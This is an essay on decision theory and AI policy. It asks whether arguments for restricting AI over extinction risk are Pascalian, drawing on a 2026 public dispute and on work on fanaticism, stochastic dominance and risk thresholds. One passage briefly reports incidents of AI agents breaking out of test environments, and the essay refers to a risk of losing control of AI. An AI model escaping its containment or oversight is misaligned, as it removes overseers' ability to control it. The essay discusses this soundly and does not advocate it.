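# Telling prudent reasoning about unlikely AI catastrophe from Pascalian reasoning

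## What is Pascalian reasoning, and why is AI policy accused of it?

In Pascalian reasoning, the size of the stakes settles a decision, regardless of the probability or how weak the evidence for it is. The name comes from Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician who argued that a person unsure whether God exists should bet on God, because the possible reward is infinite. Critics of AI regulation apply the term to the argument that governments should restrict AI because it might kill everyone. Defenders reply that the chance is far larger than the ones that make Pascal's argument notorious, and that societies routinely guard against much less likely disasters. Philosophers and AI researchers had argued over this for years before a resignation in September 2026 brought the debate to the general public's attention.

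### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability that helps to build its own successors) and "gambling with our lives" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He added that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

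Within a couple of hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects these posts and several more from people at the same companies. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, gave no percentage. He saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

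Critics replied quickly, with different complaints. The engineer Jake Gold accepted that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them, but he objected to the 10%. Nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold (2026) therefore argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that the number has no data or model behind it and gets its authority from the job title of the person who gives it. Two days later Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton in 2018, disputed the danger itself. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about extinction, and he blamed recent incidents of AI agents breaking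 out of test environments on the environments' bad design.

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former Treasury minister in Britain called for a treaty on superintelligence (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). A senior Pentagon official dismissed the whole thing as a "doom loop" (Constantin 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). By then Coxon's post had passed 100 million views. Lichtenberg points out that the size of the audience is no evidence for the claim, because people more senior than Coxon had given much the same warning since 2023 to far fewer readers.

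The website Techdirt had already invoked Pascal on 9 September, when it ran Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, a piece on researchers' calls for a slowdown, under the mock department name "Pascal's-AI-wager".

### Expected value and Pascal's wager

The accusation involves expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes a game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The player gains $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails, so the expected value is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = 50 cents, and somebody who cares only about expected value should play.

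Under this rule, a rare outcome can still matter. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a fire that does $1 million of damage has an expected cost of $1,000 a year, so it is reasonable for a homeowner to spend $500 to remove that chance. The rule becomes a problem when the possible loss or prize grows without limit.

Pascal's prize does. In the standard modern reading of his argument, a person can wager for God or against God, and God either exists or does not:

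| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | infinite reward | some finite value, *a* |
| Wager against God | some finite value, *b* | some finite value, *c* |

Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The expected value of wagering for God is (∞ × *p*) + *a*(1 − *p*), which is infinite for any *p* above zero. The expected value of wagering against is *bp* + *c*(1 − *p*), which is finite. Wagering for God therefore wins by the same infinite margin whether *p* is one half or one in a trillion. When people use "Pascalian" as an insult, they mean that the size of the probability makes no difference to the argument's conclusion.

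The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. One of them might reward only the followers of a rival religion, or only atheists. Each offers an infinite reward, and we have no way to tell which infinite reward is bigger. For a long time, people could therefore suppose that the problem was the infinity, and that calculations with finite numbers were safe.

### Pascal's mugging

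In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, found that the problem remains even when the stakes are finite. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside the universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (three to the three to the three, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall, and 3^^^^3 is larger still, by a margin that has no everyday comparison.

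The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the threat still has some probability of being true. Yudkowsky was thinking of a reasoner that follows a formal version of Occam's razor and gives each hypothesis a probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. Twenty more bits make a hypothesis about a million times less likely. But one more arrow takes only a few more bits to write down, and it turns 7.6 trillion into a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion layers tall. The stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks, so the threat dominates the reasoner's calculation however sceptical it was at the start.

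The stranger might instead kill the people because he got the money, but this cancels the case for paying only if it is exactly as likely as his killing them because he didn't. With stakes this large, any difference between the two probabilities determines which choice has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky said that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the five dollars, that he had no satisfactory solution, and that an AI built to maximise expected value might lack the good sense to refuse.

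Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, is the version most philosophers know, a short dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him ten times its contents tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a one-in-1,000 chance that the man will keep his word, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal refuses, with good reason. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he finds it much harder to believe that the man will bring 20,000 livres than 100.

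In general, if the mugger offers *N* and the probability that he delivers it is *p*(*N*), the offer is worth *N* × *p*(*N*). Pascal is safe as long as doubling the offer at least halves the probability. So the mugger claims to have magical powers and asks Pascal for a single probability that he will deliver on *any* promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, which means the probability no longer falls as the offer grows. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. On Pascal's own figures that is worth 100 expected days, so he hands over the wallet.

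Whether a rational agent must pay depends on the formal theory of fanaticism, the view that any sure good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. For the AI debate, the dialogue matters mostly as an example of how an argument can go wrong. A stranger with no evidence gets his victim to name a probability, and the expected-value calculation then favors paying him.

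Yudkowsky soon came to think that people were wrong to dismiss a gamble as another Pascal's wager just because it had a big payoff. According to a summary of his *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009), the size of the payoff was never the flaw, because a large payoff does not mean that its probability is small or that some opposite possibility cancels it. This seems plainly right. A nuclear war would be about as bad as anything in human history, and nobody thinks its severity alone makes worrying about it silly.

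### Four charges under one name

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they state that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, but people mean different things by the term. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everybody dies. The time span can also change when an estimate is repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which Shendruk reported as "by 2030".

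"Pascalian" is used just as loosely. In the AI debate it covers at least four separate charges: that the probability is tiny, that the probability is invented, that the argument rests entirely on the size of the stakes, and that the proposed action would make almost no difference. A 10% risk isn't tiny, but the other charges may still apply.

**The probability is tiny.** This charge fits the mugging most literally, but it is the weakest against people like Hubinger. His 10% is about fifteen orders of magnitude larger than the credence Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely extinction was in the next decade, answered 10%, 20%, 50%, and even 99%, but never one in a sextillion. Its author's own guess was about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair, and people reason about chances like that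 every day.

These estimates could still be wrong. According to the essay, people who find the evidence for doom convincing tend to take jobs in AI safety, so a poll of the field will be biased upward. Someone who agrees with LeCun can still hold that the true probability is negligible, but that is a factual disagreement, which has to be argued with evidence about AI and can't be settled by calling the other side's reasoning Pascalian.

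**The probability is invented.** Critics object that the probability has no basis, even if it is large. Gold and Shendruk make this charge, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for it more fully. The charge invokes Pascal because the mugger's argument works only if Pascal names some probability, and he names one despite having no grounds for any.

A 10% risk can be entirely open to this charge. But even if the 10% figure has no basis, the right figure need not be zero, or even lower than 10%. Axios suggests that inside the labs the number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People can also warn of catastrophe without giving a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but still found the pace of development "frankly terrifying". Pascal's arithmetic does not help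 either side decide how to act when nobody can supply a good probability.

**The conclusion depends only on the size of the stakes.** An argument is open to this charge if its conclusion would stay the same even if the probability were a million times smaller. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour shows how easily existential risk lends itself to such arguments. His mugger tells a modern Pascal in a pub that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that only the brewery's struggling vaccine business can stop it, if Pascal will buy one more pint. Pascal gives the plague a chance of one in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, which makes one in a quadrillion overall. But if humanity survives, some ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance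 humanity will die out early from some other cause. That reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still an excellent return on the £2 the pint costs.

Some versions of the case for restricting AI do look like this. A reader who replied to *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argued that the essay had not addressed the claim that critics really object to as Pascalian, which is that the future may hold septillions of people, so even minute changes in extinction risk outweigh every other concern. The reader added that a higher chance of early extinction makes that vast future less likely, so a high p(doom) makes this version of the argument *more* Pascalian.

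Other versions of the argument do not depend on the vast future. A 10% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If the chance were one in a quadrillion, the expected loss would be less than a hundred-thousandth of one life, and the argument would fail. These versions therefore depend on the size of the probability, unlike Pascal's wager, which reaches the same conclusion for any probability above zero.

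**The action would make almost no difference.** A p(doom) is usually a baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the action in question. A decision should depend on how much the action changes that probability. Suppose the baseline is 10% and some law would lower it to 9.9999%. The law's benefit should then be calculated from the one-in-a-million reduction, and quoting the 10% in support of the law is misleading.

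People also call an individual's work on preventing extinction a Pascal's wager, because one researcher or donor has almost no chance of being the person who prevents it. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* gives a good answer, which is that by this standard nobody should ever work on a large problem, since one person rarely decides the outcome even when many people together plainly do. This argument defends a small contribution only when the combined effort has a real chance of working.

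Some people in the September dispute did discuss how much an action would change the risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving. In his post, Hubinger put the baseline risk above 10% and said that Anthropic has no plan yet for solving the problem. He did not estimate how much of that risk a pause, a treaty or a licensing law would remove, and the answer can't be worked out from those two statements.

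## Must a rational agent act on any chance, however small?

Fanaticism is the view that a rational agent must act on any chance, however small, if enough is at stake. Stated exactly, it is the claim that for every finite good *x* and every probability *p* above zero, there is a finite good *y* such that getting *y* with probability *p* is better than getting *x* for certain. The matching principle for losses is that suffering any given loss for certain is better than running even a minute risk of a sufficiently terrible one. The AI debate is about a loss, whereas philosophers mostly work with gains. But nearly every problem they find has a counterpart for losses.

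Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit has to accept fanaticism. If *p* is one in a million, that chance of a prize worth more than a million times as much as *x* has a higher expected value than *x* does. In general, *y* has to be worth more than 1/*p* times as much as *x*, and such a *y* always exists if value has no upper limit. Many moral views set no such limit. For example, if each additional happy life improves the world by the same amount, adding enough lives can produce any amount of value.

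*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000. The money could buy bednets that would certainly save one person from dying of malaria. It could instead fund speculative research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, which might let blissful lives continue indefinitely in the far future. Suppose the research donation has a one in 10^100 chance of making the difference. If enough future lives are at stake, the research has the higher expected value, even though funding it would almost certainly achieve nothing and the person the bednets would have saved would die.

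Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive himself, but he gives his intuition little weight because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. In another, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk at all. These findings are good reasons not to dismiss a 1% risk, but much weaker reasons to distrust the intuition about a chance of one in 10^100.

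### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that dropping expected value does not get rid of the problem. A dying woman holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and her chance of getting it by 0.999.

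| Swaps | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 sextillion |

After 50,000 swaps she will almost certainly die that night, yet no single swap looks like the mistake. Each one multiplies her expected years by 9.99, so maximizing expected value means accepting every swap. But someone who has never heard of expected value may also think that ten times as many years is worth a 0.1% cut in the chance of getting them.

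Suppose that a big enough increase in a prize can always make up for a slight enough cut in its probability. Then a finite chain of trades, each one an improvement, leads from any sure thing to a gamble with any chance of winning, however small. Suppose also that "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Then the last gamble is better than the sure thing, a conclusion known as fanaticism.

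Beckstead and Thomas call theories that imply this conclusion *reckless*. On a *timid* theory, at least one swap is not an improvement, because keeping a slightly higher probability of one prize is at least as good as taking a slightly lower probability of any finite prize, however large. On a *non-transitive* theory, every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

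Few philosophers choose non-transitivity. A person whose preferences run in a circle may pay for a series of trades that leaves her with what she had at the start and less money. People who want to avoid fanaticism therefore usually accept some form of timidity, either by ignoring small probabilities or by putting an upper limit on value.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently revived the idea. Smith argues that nobody can assign perfectly precise probabilities, so a usable theory must tolerate small errors, including errors about whether a probability is zero. Wilkinson replies that if a person may ignore probabilities below some small number ε, that rule needs a margin of error too, so she may ignore anything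 below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually any probability at all. He also points out that the version Smith prefers doesn't rule out fanaticism, because in any gamble with finitely many outcomes it sets the cut-off below the probability of the least likely one.

Monton's reason is that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a very long series of gambles, but a human life is too short for one-in-a-trillion bets to be likely to succeed. This argument is somewhat persuasive when only one person's life is at stake. It is less persuasive in ethics, where how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so long shots have many more chances to succeed.

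Any such theory needs a cut-off, and it's hard to justify putting it in one place rather than another. The verdicts also depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the devil offers ten years of happy life with probability one half. Treated as a single outcome, this is well above the cut-off. But one could also divide it into a huge number of slightly different ten-year lives, each with a probability below the cut-off, and then the person should ignore the whole offer.

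Beckstead and Thomas describe a repair they call tail discounting, which ignores the very best and very worst results of each gamble, up to a small total probability, except to break ties. How outcomes are divided then no longer matters, but the cut-off is as awkward as before. If the cut-off is 0.00001, a person who turns down every prize at that probability must still give up any sure good for some prize at 0.000011. And creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the cut-off is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

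These are objections to making it a basic principle of rationality to ignore small probabilities, but a regulator who uses a cut-off to save time can accept some arbitrariness.

### Putting a ceiling on value

The other kind of timid theory keeps the expected-value formula but caps the utilities it assigns to outcomes, so that they approach an upper limit without passing it. Once the utility of the devil's prize is near that limit, multiplying the prize by ten adds almost no utility, and the woman can sensibly stop trading.

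It is natural to value each extra dollar less than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of choosing $1 million for certain over a one-in-10^100 chance of a blank cheque, which seems perfectly reasonable. It is much less natural to value lives this way, because saving a third person doesn't count for less when two others are already safe.

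The cap also implies that people should turn down enormous gains to avoid a trivial extra risk. If the utility of saving lives has a limit, then for some number *n*, saving *n* lives with probability *p* is better than saving any finite number with probability 0.99*p*. Beckstead and Thomas give an even odder case. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life comes very close to the limit, and a coin toss will give a person that many years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Under the cap, she should refuse an offer to raise the heads prize to 10^80 years in exchange for one more second of misery on tails.

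An agent whose utility is capped may still act on some long shots. Suppose the historians of a utopia are almost sure that its past was happy too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. One policy would modestly help everyone alive if the past was good. Another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already near the cap and further improvement adds very little utility, so bounded utility can favor the second policy.

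For losses, the equivalent of a ceiling is a floor. Past a certain point, making a catastrophe worse would barely matter, so an agent near the floor would gamble wildly. Beckstead and Thomas rightly find a floor less plausible than a ceiling, since additional miserable lives don't seem to get less bad as their number grows.

### Stochastic dominance

A weaker rule, that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option, may give sensible answers without a cut-off or a cap. One option stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching any given payoff level is at least as high, and for some level higher. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin, one paying $1 on heads and the other paying $2 on tails. The heads ticket does better if the coin lands heads, but the tails ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a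 better chance of paying at least $2, so it dominates. Almost no one thinks it can be rational to choose a dominated option.

Tarsney proposes only one rule, which is that an option is permissible if no alternative stochastically dominates it. By itself, this rule looks far too weak, because it doesn't even require a person to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

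This changes because someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there is apart from her own choice. Suppose she can either do nothing or take a gamble that saves two lives if a coin lands heads and loses one if it lands tails. Pick any total *T*. The gamble raises the world's total to at least *T* if the rest of the world is up to two units short of *T* and the coin lands heads. It lowers the total below *T* if the rest of the world is less than one unit over *T* and the coin lands tails. When her uncertainty is spread widely and smoothly enough, the two-unit range below *T* is always more probable than the one-unit range above it. The gamble then improves the chance of reaching every total, so it dominates doing nothing.

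The effect is strong even with modest uncertainty. Tarsney supposes that the agent is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of a central figure. An option will cause one death with probability one half, save two people with probability *p*, and otherwise do nothing. Expected value favors the option when *p* is above 0.25, and stochastic dominance requires it when *p* is above about 0.25226.

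But suppose that, against the same background, the agent can sacrifice one life for a chance *p* of saving an enormous number. The inequalities imply that dominance never requires this sacrifice when *p* is below about 0.6%, however large the number. She may either take the bet or decline it.

The 0.6% threshold shrinks as background uncertainty grows, and Tarsney thinks an uncertainty of a few hundred lives is absurdly small for anyone who cares about the whole world. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that realistic uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets would make many gambles rationally required at probabilities as low as one in a billion, and probably well below that.

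### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to defend fanaticism. Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks some long shot is no better than a certain modest gain, however big the prize. Suppose she is also uncertain about how well life went in ancient Egypt, which neither option can affect. If that uncertainty is wide enough and has the right shape, a long shot with a large enough prize stochastically dominates the sure gain, and she has to prefer it. Her choice between two charities today therefore depends on how unsure she is about people who died thousands of years ago. If she caps utility, her position may be even worse, because her choice can depend on what actually happened to them.

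Wilkinson's proof involves an extraordinary amount of uncertainty. It uses a distribution whose spread is at least the sure gain divided by the probability of the long shot. For a sure gain of one life and a long shot with a probability of one in 10^100, the spread is at least 10^100 lives. He concedes that people may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem in practice, but thinks it absurd that their beliefs about Egypt should matter at all.

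Wilkinson then moves the example to the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less. Years of research could tell the agent exactly how much value there was. She already knows that, whatever the answer, she would go back to thinking the long shot no better than the sure gain. Yet until she does the research, she must prefer the long shot. He finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

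The argument seems to rest on the principle that if you know you won't think A better than B whatever you find out, you shouldn't think A better than B now. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that this principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false.

His proof uses a relative of the St Petersburg game, in which a gambler has a one-half chance of winning 2 units of value, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. If fanaticism is true, some gambles like this are better than any prize they can yield. Suppose an agent compares two independent gambles of this kind, identical except that the second is slightly improved. The improved gamble stochastically dominates the plain one, so it is better. But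 once the agent learns the improved gamble's result, she has a finite prize, and the plain gamble, still unplayed, is better than that. She knew beforehand that this would happen whatever the prize was.

So Wilkinson's argument can't work in that form. But Russell doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. A weaker learning principle, restricted to cases with finitely many possible answers, is consistent with fanaticism. Combined with some other plausible assumptions, it implies fanaticism about gains or about losses. He thinks all the consistent positions are very strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

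### Small changes to a large risk

Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that real decisions are seldom like the choices discussed so far, which were mostly between a sure thing and a tiny chance. A candidate may have an even chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Likewise, the risk of extinction might be substantial, and a donation might reduce it by a minute amount. Bostrom once estimated that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 lives. If that figure has a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^30 lives in expectation.

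Anyone who finds this reasoning fanatical needs a stronger principle than the ones above. They must hold that some sure improvement always beats a small enough shift of probability from a terrible outcome to a wonderful one, whatever the initial probabilities. Tail discounting doesn't imply this. If the risk of extinction falls from 50% to slightly under 50%, neither outcome is in the tail, so tail discounting gives the same result as expected value. Bounded utility doesn't guarantee the principle either. If the world will very probably survive and flourish, a further sure benefit adds little utility, and an even smaller cut in the risk of extinction can be worth more.

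Worse, the stronger principle leads to a guaranteed loss. Suppose a sure improvement of one unit always matters more to the agent than any shift in probability of one in 1,000 or less. A wheel with 1,000 equal slots will pay her 1,001 units wherever it stops. She is offered a trade that adds one unit to every slot except the first, which drops to 1. Following her principle, she accepts. The next trade adds one unit to every slot except the second, which drops to 2. She accepts this too, and continues in the same way through all 1,000 slots. Every slot now pays 1,000, one unit less than she was sure of at the start.

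Someone maximizing expected value would have refused each trade, because a 99.9% chance of gaining one unit doesn't quite make up for a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. Tarsney allows that someone who ignores only shifts in probability below one in 10^15 would need 10^15 trades to return to where she started, so nobody is likely to exploit her. Still, he considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

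Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should deny that it is *required*, without requiring its opposite. On this permissive view, a long shot and a sure gain can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. An agent with such preferences may make the first 999 trades with the wheel. She refuses the last because it would leave her with something plainly worse than what she began with. The rule that forbids only dominated options is one theory of this kind. Permissiveness avoids the worst results of both fanaticism and its opposite, but it does so by giving no advice in the hardest cases. Tarsney's only argument against accepting fanaticism is that it is so counterintuitive.

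### One in a hundred and one in ten thousand

Fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero. Its opponents need only hold that some probability, such as one in a quadrillion, is too small to matter. They can still support spending heavily to prevent a one-in-100 or one-in-10,000 catastrophe. A fanatic can oppose a particular precaution against the same catastrophe because it costs more than the expected harm it would prevent. Accepting or rejecting fanaticism therefore doesn't settle whether a government should act on a risk of that size.

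Acting on such a risk also doesn't depend on astronomical stakes, since even at one in 10,000 the expected loss among people now alive is 800,000 lives. If Tarsney is right about background uncertainty, such probabilities are also well within the range where even his permissive rule can require people to follow expected value, at least if they care about the total value in the world. But a law that cuts a 10% risk by only one part in 10^20 is still very unlikely to make a difference, and whether it is worth any real sacrifice depends on the unsolved problems above. A law that cuts the same risk by one part in 10,000 raises more ordinary questions about whether the estimate is right and what the law would cost.

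## How small must a probability be before it can be ignored?

A practical cut-off can follow what careful people already do, without relying on a theory of fanaticism. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that nobody should raise the worry about Pascal's mugging for probabilities of one in a million or higher, because people and institutions routinely reduce such risks or insure against them. He doesn't say that people may ignore anything smaller.

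Lewis's main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Fatal crashes from engine failure are much rarer, and Lewis puts them at no more than one per million flights. Airliners nevertheless have more than one engine, pilots practise handling engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine stops during take-off. A pilot who skips the planning will almost certainly land safely, but nobody regards the planning as a case of Pascal's mugging.

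Voting involves even smaller probabilities. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters and *k* is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With more than 10 million voters, that is less than one in a million. But electing the better government would benefit the whole electorate, so a public-spirited person can still have good reason to vote. She would lose that reason if she had to ignore every chance below one in a million.

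The philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar point about stakes in *Correspondence* (1981). He allowed that if only one life is at risk, a one-in-a-million chance may be too small to be worth considering. But he noted that most people wouldn't say the same to a nuclear engineer whose mistake might kill a million.

Lewis thinks 10^-10 seems "reasonably pascalian" and 10^-2 definitely doesn't, and he leaves the exact boundary open. He accepts that different rules may apply at 10^-60. He also accepts that airlines may spend too much on safety, but if they do, their mistake is buying precautions that cost more than they are worth, which ordinary expected-value arithmetic can show. This seems right, but it leaves out that aviation, unlike AI, has millions of flights from which to estimate the risk. How well supported a probability is and how large it is are separate questions.

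### Per event, per year, per century

A threshold of one in a million is incomplete without a unit of exposure, such as "per flight" or "per year". If a risk has the same probability *p* every year, its probability over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *np* when *np* is small. A risk of one in a million per year is therefore about one in 10,000 per century.

Converting a risk to a shorter period can make almost any risk look negligible. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade, spread evenly, is about 1% a year, one in 35,000 a day and one in 50 million a minute. The per-minute figure is far below Lewis's threshold.

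Lewis raises this problem himself, with the example of crossing a road without looking. He estimates that doing this once in Britain carries roughly an eight-in-a-million risk of injury. Someone who did it every day for 80 years would have about a one-in-five chance of being hit.

The same thing happens when people divide a precaution into parts. Suppose a safety programme consists of 1,000 inspections, which together cut the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000. If they contribute equally, each inspection cuts it by one in 10 million. A manager who ignores anything below one in a million will cancel every inspection, even though the programme as a whole is well above his threshold. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that such a person is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both fall below his threshold, so he has no reason to choose the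 safer of two designs with risks that low.

Lewis's solution is that a risk isn't Pascalian if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. The word "reasonable" matters a lot, because even a risk of 10^-10 a year reaches one in a million over 10,000 years. The most sensible unit is probably the whole course of action somebody is choosing, for as long as it lasts. An airline chooses a training programme for all its pilots, and a legislature chooses a licensing system for AI, so each should consider the total effect of its choice.

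### The chance of making a difference

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by pointing to the high claimed probabilities of AI disaster. This compares the threshold for ignoring a probability with the baseline risk instead of with how much an action would change that risk.

*AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (Thornley, 2026) illustrates the mistake with a story. God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. When you object that this sounds like a mugging, he replies that it can't be one, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%. You should obviously keep your wallet, because the chance that paying him would change the result is minute.

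Thornley still thinks that working on AI safety isn't a Pascal's mugging. He argues that the outcome is unsettled and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and heads of AI companies. Such connections are weak evidence of influence. If everybody has 150 acquaintances and their circles don't overlap, each person is within four steps of about 500 million others, and a president can't listen to all of them.

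Readers made a better case in their replies to the post. One replied that people usually mention a high p(doom) when discussing what governments should do, and that governments plainly could reduce the risk. Thornley agreed that this argument works in that setting. It works for government action in general, though a particular bill might still achieve nothing.

Another reader pointed out that tiny contributions can add up, as the inspections do. If 10,000 people each cut the risk by one in a million, together they cut it by one percentage point.

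A third reply was that anyone with a small chance of averting catastrophe also has a small chance of causing it. People in the field think some respected projects make catastrophe more likely, and they disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted that both chances count. A person's net effect may therefore be much smaller than their chance of helping, or even negative.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates individual contributions in microdooms, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. A simple model with diminishing returns implies that one additional career averts 49 microdooms, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in 20,000. The post describes its models as extremely naive. They assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20%, and the result depends heavily on how many people already work in the field.

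One in 20,000 is well above Lewis's threshold, yet some people who accept a figure like this still find it Pascalian to devote a career to such a chance, though they don't mind spending an hour voting at much worse odds. Their objection makes more sense as one about the effort required, since a chance that easily justifies an hour of work may not justify forty years of it.

### What regulators tolerate

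Some regulators have published guidelines on how small a risk must be to be acceptable. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. As a guideline, a risk is broadly acceptable if it gives an individual at most a one-in-a-million chance of death a year, which is roughly the risk from electricity. A risk imposed on a member of the public in society's wider interest becomes unacceptable above a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year. Even when a risk is broadly acceptable, firms must take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

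HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The limit comes from a study of the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

The risk of extinction shows why a regulator needs to limit risk to society as well as to individuals. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's risk would also be one in a million, which is within HSE's guideline for individuals. But the expected loss would be 8,000 lives a year, and all the deaths would occur in a single event.

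Applying the 50-death limit to larger accidents requires a rule for how the tolerable frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major chemical sites and has since withdrawn, assumed that the two are inversely proportional. The limit for *N* or more deaths is then (1/5,000) × (50/*N*), or 0.01/*N*, per year.

| Deaths | Highest tolerable frequency |
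|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million a year |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion a year |

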